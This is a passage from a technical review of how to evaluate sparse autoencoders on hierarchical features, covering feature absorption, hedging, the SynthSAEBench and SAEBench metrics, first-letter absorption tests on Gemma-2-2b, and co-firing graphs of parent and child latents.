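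The most frequent features become the roots, the next most frequent become their children, and so on. As a result, all 2,688 features that have children are among the 4,096 most frequent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this size has room for every parent but not for most of the leaves, so both hedging and absorption can occur.

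### Scoring directions and firing

Once the features are known, an evaluator can check a latent's direction and its firing rule separately. SynthSAEBench has a main score for each.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) scores directions. Despite its name, it is an average of cosines. The evaluator computes the absolute cosine between every latent's direction $w_j$ and every feature's direction $u_i$, then pairs latents with features one to one so that the total is as large as possible. With $L$ latents and $N$ features, the score is

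$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot u_i| .$$

Firing F1 treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, and the benchmark averages it over all latents. This score doesn't use the one-to-one pairing, so several latents can count as detectors for the same feature. A third metric, uniqueness, is the number of different features chosen this way divided by the number of latents, so it falls when latents share a feature.

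The scores are easiest to see on the dog data. As before, 20% of inputs show another animal and 10% show a dog, but now let what is special about dogs have strength 0.75, so a dog is $a + 0.75d$. An absorbed dog latent points along that sum, which is $0.8a + 0.6d$ when scaled to length one. The cosines are:

| | "animal" feature | "dog" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent | 1 | 0 |
| Dog latent | 0.8 | 0.6 |

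The best one-to-one pairing matches each latent with the feature of the same name, so MCC is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. F1 instead compares each latent with its closest feature, which for the dog latent is "animal". The dog latent detects only a third of all animals, so its F1 is 0.5. The animal latent detects the other two thirds, so its F1 is 0.8. The average F1 is 0.65 and uniqueness is 0.5, although the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly.

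Firing F1 cannot detect soft absorption, because it records whether a latent fires but not how strongly. Suppose the animal latent fires on dogs at strength 0.44, and the dog latent supplies the rest along $0.6a + 0.8d$. Both latents fire on exactly the right inputs, so F1 is 1, but MCC is 0.9.

The lowest realistic MCC on SynthSAEBench is about 0.15, because even a random direction has a neighbour that close. MCC can also be 1 when 12,288 features have no latent, because an SAE with 4,096 latents is scored on only 4,096 pairs.

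Both scores average over all latents, so neither isolates the parent-child relation. The synthetic data allow a more direct check. For each parent, an evaluator can compare its latent's recall on inputs where one of its children is present with its recall on inputs where none is. A faithful parent latent has the same recall on both. In the absorbed pair above, the animal latent's recall is 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs.

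### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs (L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts for each. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on all three measures. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 that peaked at about 0.88, even though their explained variance was poor. Matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. Anyone choosing between these two designs by reconstruction would have picked the one that was worse at recovering features.

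The Matryoshka result may be partly due to group sizes that suited the trees. The nested groups held 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the four levels of the trees held 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features, so the smallest group had exactly one latent for each root. Researchers could not arrange this for a language model, where the sizes of the levels are unknown. Matryoshka SAEs also led on a version with deeper trees, in which each parent had two children and there were six levels below the root. This makes it less likely that the matching sizes explain the whole result, but the deeper version also had 128 roots.

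Raising L0, the number of active latents, increased recall and lowered precision, because latents fired on more of the right inputs and more of the wrong ones. Chanin (2026) reused these data in an audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for every design except Matryoshka, while MCC held level or rose gently. The best design at a given L0 can therefore depend on which score is used.

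For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear classifier can get almost all the information it needs to detect these features from the data. The SAEs' lower scores therefore reflect how they learn. The probes' average accuracy was 0.9998, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare features because a detector that never fires is right 99.9% of the time about a feature that appears in one input in a thousand.

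SAEs have since closed the gap in F1. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes how Chanin had Anthropic's AI model Claude work on the benchmark with little supervision. Within about two days, Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter who had run a similar search reported an F1 of 0.989, above the probes' score. One of Claude's changes was an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few steps. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents matched the true features less well, so here too better reconstruction came with worse recovery.

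MCC still has room to improve, and the reconstruction loss may be limiting it. Chanin gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the true firing strengths, so it had only the directions to learn. Its MCC was about 0.87. A dictionary made of the true directions would score 1, so training for reconstruction moved the directions away from the true ones even when every latent fired correctly. One would expect this from hedging, since most of the features had no latent of their own.

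### Why two tests of matching pursuit disagree

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about matching pursuit. In its synthetic experiment, Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with L1-penalised, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and only matching pursuit recovered the whole structure.

Their data have 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven are top-level features, and three of those have three children each. Each input contains exactly one top-level feature and at most one of its children. Features on different levels are exactly orthogonal, and the experimenters can set how much features on the same level overlap. They scored each dictionary on how far its overlaps within a level were from the true ones, and on how much overlap it showed between levels, where there should be none.

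When the overlap within levels was zero or a moderate 0.3, matching pursuit recovered every direction and every firing strength. The L1-penalised and BatchTopK SAEs generally fired the right latents, but the child latents' directions contained the parent's, and parent latents fired too weakly when a child was present. This is soft absorption, which an F1 score for firing would have missed. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs, but they introduced negative overlaps between siblings that the true directions did not have. At an overlap of 0.6, matching pursuit recovered only part of the structure within levels, and at 0.9 every design did badly.

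Both experiments include a hierarchy and build a child input by adding the child's direction to its parent's. The right angle between parent and child also nearly holds in SynthSAEBench, where most pairs of directions have a cosine close to zero. The experiments differ mainly in other ways.

| | *From Flat to Hierarchical* | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 20 in 20 | 16,384 in 768 |
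| Average number of features present | 1.36 | 34 |
| Latents | Enough for every feature | 4,096, a quarter of the features |
| Child's strength | Independent of the parent's | Scales with the parent's |
| When matching pursuit stops | When little of the input is left | After a fixed number of latents |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of overlap between features by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap grew, explained variance rose for matching pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell at the same time. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction.

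For example, suppose an input contains feature A at strength 1, but the dictionary has no latent for A. It does have a latent for feature B, which is absent from the input, and that latent's direction has a cosine of 0.15 with A's. If the latent fires at strength 0.15, the squared error drops from 1 to 0.9775, even though B is absent. A matching pursuit encoder with a step left will fire this latent, or another that reduces the error more. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold above 0.15 will stay off. In the toy data with no overlap, the latent for an absent feature is orthogonal to the input, so firing it doesn't reduce the error.

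Absorption also carries a larger penalty on the toy data than in the earlier dog example, where strengths were fixed. Parent and child strengths vary independently around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a single latent pointing along their sum rarely fits exactly and leaves an average squared error of 0.0625. On about five in six such inputs, the remainder is large enough that the encoder has to use another latent. With the faithful pair, the encoder finishes in two steps and leaves no remainder. In SynthSAEBench, the ratio between a child's strength and its parent's varies less, so a combined latent fits better and the penalty is smaller.

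So the two results are compatible. Matching pursuit handles a clean hierarchy well when features barely overlap and every feature can have a latent, but does badly when features are crowded and latents are scarce. Only the effect of crowding has direct support, because the other differences in the table changed together. Adding those differences to the toy data one at a time would show how much each contributes. Costa and colleagues say they didn't set out to propose a better SAE, and that matching pursuit may work poorly on flat or entangled features.

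Language models are probably closer to the crowded case. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0. Matching pursuit again had the best reconstruction, but its latents were worse at classifying labelled concepts and showed more absorption. The post covers only three matching pursuit SAEs on one layer, and Chanin describes it as not rigorous. Costa and colleagues found higher explained variance for matching pursuit on four vision models, but both accounts predict good reconstruction, so that result doesn't distinguish between them.

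### Missing features without any hierarchy

An SAE cannot represent a parent and child separately if it has not found both features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the features in synthetic data with no hierarchy. The data have 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, and about 20 are active on an average input. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so neither too few latents nor a wrong L0 can explain a failure.

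In the more realistic of two versions, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. These percentages are shares of all features, unlike MCC on SynthSAEBench, and whether a feature counts as recovered depends on its cosine with the nearest latent.

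The three weaker designs found almost only the most frequent features. With this spread of frequencies, the most frequent 7% of features account for about half of all firings, and the most frequent 9% for nearly three fifths. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing more than nine features in ten. But frequency alone doesn't explain why TopK had the same explained variance as the other designs when it recovered about five times as many features. The other designs must have made up the difference with latents that match no feature.

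The second version gave every feature the same frequency, so no features were rare. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, at an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. If they are right, BatchTopK's freedom to use more latents on complicated inputs also makes it easier to train a wrong dictionary.

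Matryoshka's low score here is not evidence of how it handles parent and child features, because the data contained none. The features are also more crowded than in SynthSAEBench. By the formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use for random directions, a feature's closest neighbour has an average cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. SynthSAEBench's published comparison did not include TopK, so we can't tell from these two studies whether TopK would keep its advantage on hierarchical data. The objective gives reason to doubt that it would, because absorption frees one of TopK's limited slots.

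In a hierarchy, a child can never be more frequent than its parent. If SAEs tend to miss rare features, they will miss those at the lowest levels first. An evaluator should therefore report recovery by level and by frequency. Otherwise, a failure to find rare features can look like a failure to represent the hierarchy.

### An earlier score for hierarchical representations

Researchers working on generative autoencoders faced the same problem before SAEs were common. In *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) built data in which some variables exist only when another variable has a certain value. "Disentanglement" here means that each true variable has its own learned variable.

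One of their datasets, Spaceshapes, consists of small images of a moon, a star or a ship. Every shape has a position, but only moons have a phase, only stars have a shine and only ships have an angle. Some ships also have a jet, and only those ships have a jet length. A second family of datasets, Chopsticks, consists of line segments that the program can cut repeatedly. Each cut adds new variables, so the evaluator can make the hierarchy as deep as they like.

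To compare a true variable $V$ with a learned variable $Z$, they train one model to predict $Z$ from $V$ and another to predict $V$ from $Z$. Each prediction gets an $R^2$ on held-out data, with negative values set to zero, and the geometric mean of the two measures how close the variables are to a one-to-one match:

$$R^2(V \leftrightarrow Z) = \sqrt{R^2(V \to Z)\; R^2(Z \to V)} .$$

The basic score, $R^4$, takes the best match for each true variable and averages these matches. It has two faults on hierarchical data. Two variables that are both inactive on an input appear to agree there, which can inflate their match. The score also drops when a representation stores ship position and moon position separately, although a user could read off the position just as well.

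The conditional score, $R^4_c$, compares variables only on inputs where both are active. It also lets several learned variables stand for one true variable if they are never active at the same time and together cover every input where the true variable is active. On one Spaceshapes model, this raised the overall score from 0.79 to 0.89, because the model had stored position separately for different shapes. The score for jet length fell from 0.98 to 0.89 once inputs without a jet no longer counted as agreement.

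Ross and Doshi-Velez checked the scores on a model trained with the true variables as labels. Such a model should score close to 1, and it consistently did on $R^4$ and $R^4_c$ but not on four older disentanglement scores. They also counted the edits needed to turn the learned tree into the true one. Their method made no errors on eight of nine datasets, and on the hardest it generally recovered 12 of the 14 nodes.

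The conditional score would need changes before anyone used it on SAEs. Storing position separately for each shape is much like feature splitting. If a cat latent and a dog latent were scored as alternatives that never fire together, they could get a perfect score for "animal" even though no latent represents animals in general. For Ross and Doshi-Velez, such a split is a harmless difference in layout, but for someone who wants an animal detector, it is the failure the test should detect. The rule of ignoring inputs where both variables are inactive is worth keeping, and F1 also leaves out cases where the latent and the feature are both off.

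### Choosing the settings

Results on synthetic data depend on choices that nobody can yet check against a language model, such as the number of features, the depth of the trees and the amount of overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and also that real features may not all be single directions. They can match some quantities to a real model, such as the lengths of their inputs, which match those of activations in a layer of Pythia-160m. The rest are guesses, so an evaluator should vary them and see which conclusions hold.

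A sensible first test uses a small dataset with a latent for every feature, little overlap and the correct L0. A method that shows absorption there has a problem with the hierarchy itself. Reducing the number of latents then adds hedging, and reducing the number of dimensions adds overlap. Changing one setting at a time lets the evaluator tell which one caused a failure. In the matching pursuit results, either dataset alone would have given a misleading picture of the design.

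It also helps to run a control without the hierarchy, which keeps the same directions and frequencies but lets children fire without their parents. Any drop in recovery when children can fire only with their parents is then due to the hierarchy. The 5,504 features outside the trees in SynthSAEBench cannot serve as this control, because they are the rarest features in the dataset and an SAE with 4,096 latents gains little from learning them.

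Feature strengths deserve as much thought as the trees. Absorption adds reconstruction error when strengths vary independently but not when they are fixed, so testing only with independent strengths may underestimate the problem. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let each feature's strength vary more widely, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE design, and plain L1-penalised SAEs had the best MCC at the widest spreads. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most designs while slightly lowering F1.

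If the method has nested groups, at least one dataset should include parents with only two or three children and levels whose sizes differ from the group sizes.

Even a dataset with sensible settings is not a fair test of a method that someone has tuned on it. Chanin suspects that part of Claude's improvement came from overfitting to that one dataset, and has not been able to show a clear benefit on language models. The refined encoder failed on language models at the setting that had worked on synthetic data. An evaluator can reduce the risk of overfitting by tuning on some datasets and reporting scores on others that have new directions and different trees, frequencies and overlap.

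## Measure absorption with labelled concepts, and compare models at similar loss

A language model's true features are unknown, but some concepts are easy to label, such as a word's first letter, which a line of code can check. "Short" begins with S, so a "short" feature implies a "starts with S" feature. Chanin and colleagues built the first absorption test on this hierarchy in *A is for Absorption*.

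### The first-letter test, step by step

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2b and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. Each input is a single token (a word or word fragment) made of English letters. The prompt gives the first letters of a few other words as examples, then asks for the first letter of, say, "dog". The activation comes from the position of "dog". A fifth of the tokens are held back for evaluation. For each letter, the test goes as follows.

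1. Train a linear probe on the activations to detect the letter. Its direction serves as the reference direction for "starts with S", and its correct answers show which tokens carry that information.
2. Find the latents that best stand in for the probe. Start with the single latent that best detects the letter, and add the next best for as long as each addition raises F1 by more than 0.03. These are the main latents.
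3. Collect the tokens on which every main latent is silent but the probe is right.
4. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were set to zero. The preference is the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and if its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

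The absorption rate for a letter is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of the letter's tokens that the probe detects}} .$$

Suppose the probe detects 500 tokens beginning with S. The main latents do not activate on 60 of them, and on 25 of those 60 a single other latent clearly takes their place. The absorption rate is 25/500, or 5%, but the main latents miss 12% of the tokens. An evaluator should therefore report recall next to the absorption rate, because the rate leaves out every miss where no single latent clearly replaces the main ones.

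The second step also measures feature splitting by counting the main latents for each letter. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues consider such a split fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find.

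The 0.03 threshold also decides what counts as absorption. Suppose the main latent is perfect except that it does not fire on one child, which accounts for a share $s$ of the parent's cases. Adding the child's latent raises F1 from $2(1-s)/(2-s)$ to 1, a gain of $s/(2-s)$. That gain passes 0.03 when $s$ is about 6%, so the test counts a more common child as a split and only a rarer one as absorption. In the earlier example, where dogs made up a third of all animals, it would report two main latents and no absorption, so the two measures need to be read together.

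### One token in detail

Chanin and colleagues traced the word "short" through a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for S by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

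That drop could have come from something else in latent 1085, such as the meaning of "short". To check, the team removed only the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe direction. When they repeated the experiment, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "starts with S" component inside the "short" latent.

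### Results across hundreds of SAEs

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found absorption in every one. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Those SAEs explained 74% to 89% of the variance, so absorption was not limited to SAEs that reconstruct badly.

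No SAE's first-letter latents matched the probes' F1. At a low L0, the latents were precise but missed many tokens, and at a high L0 they missed few but fired on many wrong ones. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and a rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

Low precision can reduce the measured absorption rate, because a latent that fires on nearly every token is rarely silent and so rarely counts as absorbed. Some of the fall in absorption at a high L0 may therefore come from latents that fire too freely. An evaluator should check precision before treating a low absorption rate as a good result.

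The team also tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another letter. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs had a substantial effect on average, but the output changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would explain the unaffected tokens, although the experiment did not test this.

Chanin and colleagues say their absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely silent and a single latent takes over. In their toy data, soft absorption appeared as soon as the parent feature's strength varied a little. With parent and child both at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22, and it went silent only when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Soft absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, so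 it can occur even in a hierarchy with a few exceptions.

The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the latents at the original word has little effect.

### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench so that it works at every layer and includes soft absorption. They kept the probe and the main latents but replaced the causal step with a calculation. If $p$ is the probe's direction (with length one), a latent that fires at strength $f_i$ along direction $w_i$ contributes

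$$c_i = f_i\,(w_i \cdot p)$$

to the "starts with S" direction. Let $M$ be the main latents and $A$ the other latents with a positive contribution. The score for one token is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i}{\sum_{i \in A} c_i + \sum_{i \in M} c_i} .$$

This applies when the main latents contribute less than $x \cdot p$, the amount in the original activation. Otherwise the score is zero. The final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe detects. "Short" scores 1, because its main latent contributes nothing. A token that gets 3 units from its main latents and 1 unit from others scores 0.25. SAEBench's charts show one minus the score, so higher is better there.

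To compare the two versions on the dog example, suppose dogs now make up 5% of animals, so that the dog latent does not count as a split. Suppose also that the probe points exactly along the animal direction.

| | Original absorption rate | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful pair | 0 | 0 |
| Soft absorption, with the animal latent at half strength on dogs | 0 | 0.025 |
| Full absorption | 0.05 | 0.05 |
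| Hedging, with the animal latent tilted towards dogs | 0 | 0 |

On real activations, the SAEBench score is also more inclusive because the default settings turn off the method's optional minimum cosine and minimum contribution for absorbing latents. Any latent with even a slight positive overlap with the probe's direction then adds to the score. A score of 0.49 therefore means that about half of the reconstructed letter direction comes from outside the main latents, not that those latents miss 49% of tokens. Scores from the two versions should not be compared.

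### The rest of the suite

Absorption is one of eight tests in SAEBench. The cross-entropy score is another, and the other six look at different uses of an SAE.

- **Sparse probing** measures how well one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as a profession or a programming language.
- **Automated interpretability** has a language model describe a latent and then predict which texts will activate it.
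- **RAVEL** tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance with only male professors and female nurses. The evaluator removes the latents for gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.
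- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse.
- **Unlearning** tries to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other abilities.

Chanin later questioned the reliability of the spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation tests. His audit did not cover the absorption test, because it diagnoses one specific failure and is not meant to measure overall quality.

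Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs at three widths on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and of Pythia-160m. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best cross-entropy score on Gemma, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and plain ReLU. Gated and p-annealing are also variants of the basic design. Matryoshka ranked fifth, but it did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption, mostly at L0 values between 40 and 200.

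However, a low loss did not always go with high absorption. ReLU SAEs had both the worst cross-entropy score and the worst absorption. P-annealing had less absorption than Gated SAEs but a worse cross-entropy score. An evaluator therefore can't infer how two designs will rank on absorption from how they rank on loss.

### Why L0 and width must match

Within a single design, raising L0 improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. Adding latents also improves reconstruction, but it increases absorption in most designs. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a lower loss means better structure after comparing SAEs with different L0 values, or worse structure after comparing SAEs of different widths. Neither comparison would show whether one design handles a hierarchy better than another.

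The ranking of SAE designs can change with L0, so matching them at one L0 is not enough either. They differ clearly in reconstruction below an L0 of 100, but most are close between 100 and 500. Matryoshka's advantage on the structural tests often disappears above an L0 of 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves. They also gave every SAE the same training data in the same order.

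The evaluator should measure L0 after training, since an SAE with a sparsity penalty may miss its target. If two designs still differ in loss at the same L0 and width, the evaluator should report that gap next to the structural gap. It also helps to ask whether closing the loss gap would widen or narrow the structural gap.

### Comparisons on language models

Four comparisons on Gemma-2-2b cover the main ways in which loss can be a poor guide to structure. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK. *C²R* added its consistency penalty to BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues varied the width. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, studied SAEs whose training loss also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. End-to-end training includes this penalty from the start, while the alternative is to train for reconstruction alone and add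 the penalty only for a short final phase. The table gives the settings; the first, third and fourth comparisons use layer 12.

| Pattern | What changed | Latents and L0 | Loss | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar loss, different structure | *C²R* penalty added to BatchTopK | 65,536 latents, L0 of 60 to 120 | No drop in cross-entropy score | Lower |
| Similar loss, different structure | End-to-end training in place of a short final phase | About 65,000 latents, L0 of 20 to 160 | Similar cross-entropy | Notably worse |
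| Worse loss, better structure | Matryoshka in place of BatchTopK | 65,536 latents, L0 of 40 | Explained variance of 0.70, down from 0.72 | 0.05, down from 0.49 |
| Better loss, worse structure | About 65,000 latents in place of 4,000 | L0 of 40 to 200 | Better cross-entropy score | Worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka |

#### Similar loss, different structure

The *C²R* penalty compares each latent with the latent whose direction is most similar. It multiplies the square of their cosine by how strongly the two fire across a batch. In the original dog example, the squared cosine is 0 for the faithful pair and 0.5 for the absorbed pair, so the penalty applies only to the absorbed pair. When the team tried several weights for this penalty, absorption fell steadily as the weight rose, while reconstruction held steady up to a weight of 5 and began to degrade at 10. They chose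 5, so the similar loss is partly a result of how they tuned the method. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reduce absorption somewhat without reconstructing less accurately. The team reports the same pattern on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, use a simpler penalty on latents that point in similar directions. They report 65% less absorption than in traditional SAEs and similar results on most practical tasks. *C²R* also tested OrtSAE and found that it kept its cross-entropy score, though it had more absorption than C²R. OrtSAE is therefore a second case of better structure at a similar loss.

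Both papers also report less feature composition. *C²R* measures this by the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour. Since both methods directly penalise similar directions, a better score here is weak evidence. The absorption result is stronger evidence, because neither penalty uses first-letter labels.

The end-to-end SAEs had worse structure despite a similar loss. A short final phase, using 25 million of 500 million training tokens, generally matched or beat full end-to-end training on cross-entropy, except at an L0 of 20. But the end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen suggests that the two kinds of SAE may have found fundamentally different features that lead to similar predictions.

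Other explanations are possible. End-to-end training has to process text in order, so neighbouring inputs are correlated, whereas ordinary SAE training shuffles them. Karvonen suspected that this correlation caused the damage and that larger batches might help. Increasing the batch from 2 to 32 passages made little difference in the short final phase, but nobody ran the same check on full end-to-end training. End-to-end SAEs may instead be closer to what the language model computes, and the tests may favour features that people find easy to interpret. The comparison shows that SAEs with similar cross-entropy can have different latents, but not which latents are more faithful to the model.

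#### Slightly worse loss, much better structure

The Matryoshka SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained and the BatchTopK SAE left 28%, so Matryoshka's error was about 7% higher. Its absorption score was about a tenth of BatchTopK's, and it needed only one main latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. Matryoshka took about 50% longer to train.

The higher error probably doesn't explain the lower absorption. A fairer match on loss would lower BatchTopK's L0 until it, too, explained only 70% of the variance. A lower L0 tends to increase absorption, so the structural gap would probably grow. *C²R* supports the main result. Its own Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption of all the designs tested and were the only ones to lose fidelity.

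Matryoshka's disadvantage in practice may be smaller than the difference in explained variance suggests. Bussmann and colleagues found that at higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka's reconstructions as from those of competing designs. An evaluator who rejected Matryoshka because it explained two percentage points less variance would have given up a large improvement in structure for very little practical benefit.

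#### Better loss, worse structure

Adding latents is the most common way to lower an SAE's loss and the most common cause of this pattern. Karvonen and colleagues found that it continues at much larger sizes. They tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents on Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, and as width increased, the cross-entropy score kept improving while absorption kept getting worse. Chanin's matching pursuit SAEs also showed the pattern, with the best reconstruction at the same L0 but more absorption.

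Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting causes the effect of width on absorption. Matryoshka's nested loss discourages splitting, which would explain why its absorption score barely changed with width. For any other design, a wider SAE with a lower loss needs a new absorption test, even if the narrower version passed.

### How far the first-letter test can be trusted

First letters are an unusual hierarchy because they concern spelling rather than meaning and have only two levels, with each letter above many individual tokens. A hierarchy of animals has more levels and some very common child concepts, which this test would tend to record as splits. An absorption rate of 5% on letters is therefore no reason to expect the same rate on animals.

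The two-feature calculation applies to any parent and child, not just letters and words, and Bussmann and colleagues found the same holes in a latent for female words. When they trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents on that model, it kept a general latent for female names without holes, alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". This is only one case, but it suggests that Matryoshka's advantage extends beyond spelling.

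Evaluators should repeat the test on a hierarchy close to their intended use. Someone studying code could use programming languages as parents and constructs found in only one language as children. The test requires labels for the parent, a probe that detects it well, and a language model that represents it. Karvonen and colleagues found quite different patterns on Pythia-160m and suspect that such a small model represents spelling and other labelled concepts too weakly. The SAE must also have a latent for the parent. *Tree SAE* (2026), which reuses the first-letter test, counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

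Hedging can also occur when the absorption rate is low, as the table of dog solutions shows. When the animal latent tilts towards dogs, it still fires on every animal and contributes more than enough of the animal direction on dogs, so both versions of the test give a perfect result. This matters most for Matryoshka SAEs, because their small first groups encourage hedging. The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is good evidence that general latents stopped failing to fire, but it doesn't show that their directions are free of other concepts. Low cosines between latents don't rule out hedging either, since the tilted animal latent and its dog latent can be at right angles. A better check is to add latents, continue training, and see whether the old ones shift.

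The need for labels is the hardest limit to get around. Twenty-six letters involve only a small fraction of 65,536 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that all their labelled tests share this problem. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. An SAE that absorbs first letters probably absorbs other concepts too, since its training clearly allows absorption, but one that passes may still absorb concepts that nobody has labelled.

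Chanin and colleagues suggest looking instead for the mismatch between encoder and decoder weights that absorption causes. An evaluator could search for this mismatch without labels, although other causes might produce it too.

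## Test the parent-child links when no true hierarchy is known

Most latents in a large SAE have no known true features to compare against, as synthetic data do, and no labels, as the first-letter test does. An evaluator can still observe when each latent fires and how strongly, and several research groups have tried to recover a hierarchy from these activations and assess it.

The evaluator runs the SAE on many inputs and finds pairs of latents in which the more general one is nearly always active when the more specific one is. Drawing an arrow from the general latent to the specific one in each pair produces a graph, and the evaluator can then test whether its links behave as a hierarchy should.

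### Building the graph

For a candidate parent $i$ and child $j$, the simplest measure is the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. *Tree SAE* calls this activation coverage. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, a system that explains the outputs of image models through SAE latents, weight each firing by the child's strength:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} f_j(x)}{\sum_{x:\ j \text{ active}} f_j(x)} .$$

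They draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $C_{ij}$ reaches a set threshold. Because of the weighting, a silent parent lowers $C_{ij}$ more when the child fires strongly, which is when absorption is most likely to silence the parent.

An earlier method, from *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also uses co-firing but applies it to whole families. It divides the average co-firing between a parent and its children by the average co-firing among the children. A high ratio is consistent with children that share a parent and rarely fire together.

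Grandien and colleagues use the weighted measure with a threshold of 0.9. They count firings on 500,000 images and ignore latents that fire on fewer than 20 of them. They then delete top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, which are usually noise, and any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the SAE. Finally, they remove redundant arrows. They compute the scores on another 500,000 images so that links that arose by chance in the first set don't inflate the scores.

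A graph built this way cannot show full absorption directly. In the absorbed pair from the dog example, the animal latent never fires on dogs, so $C_{ij}$ is zero and there is no arrow to score. A split feature has no general latent, so it has no arrow either. Both failures make the graph smaller without lowering the scores of the remaining links. An evaluator should therefore report what share of the latents the graph contains.

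What counts as one input also matters. Wittenmayer and colleagues record firings separately for each small patch of an image. They warn that using one record per image may link "field" and "cow" just because cows tend to stand in fields.

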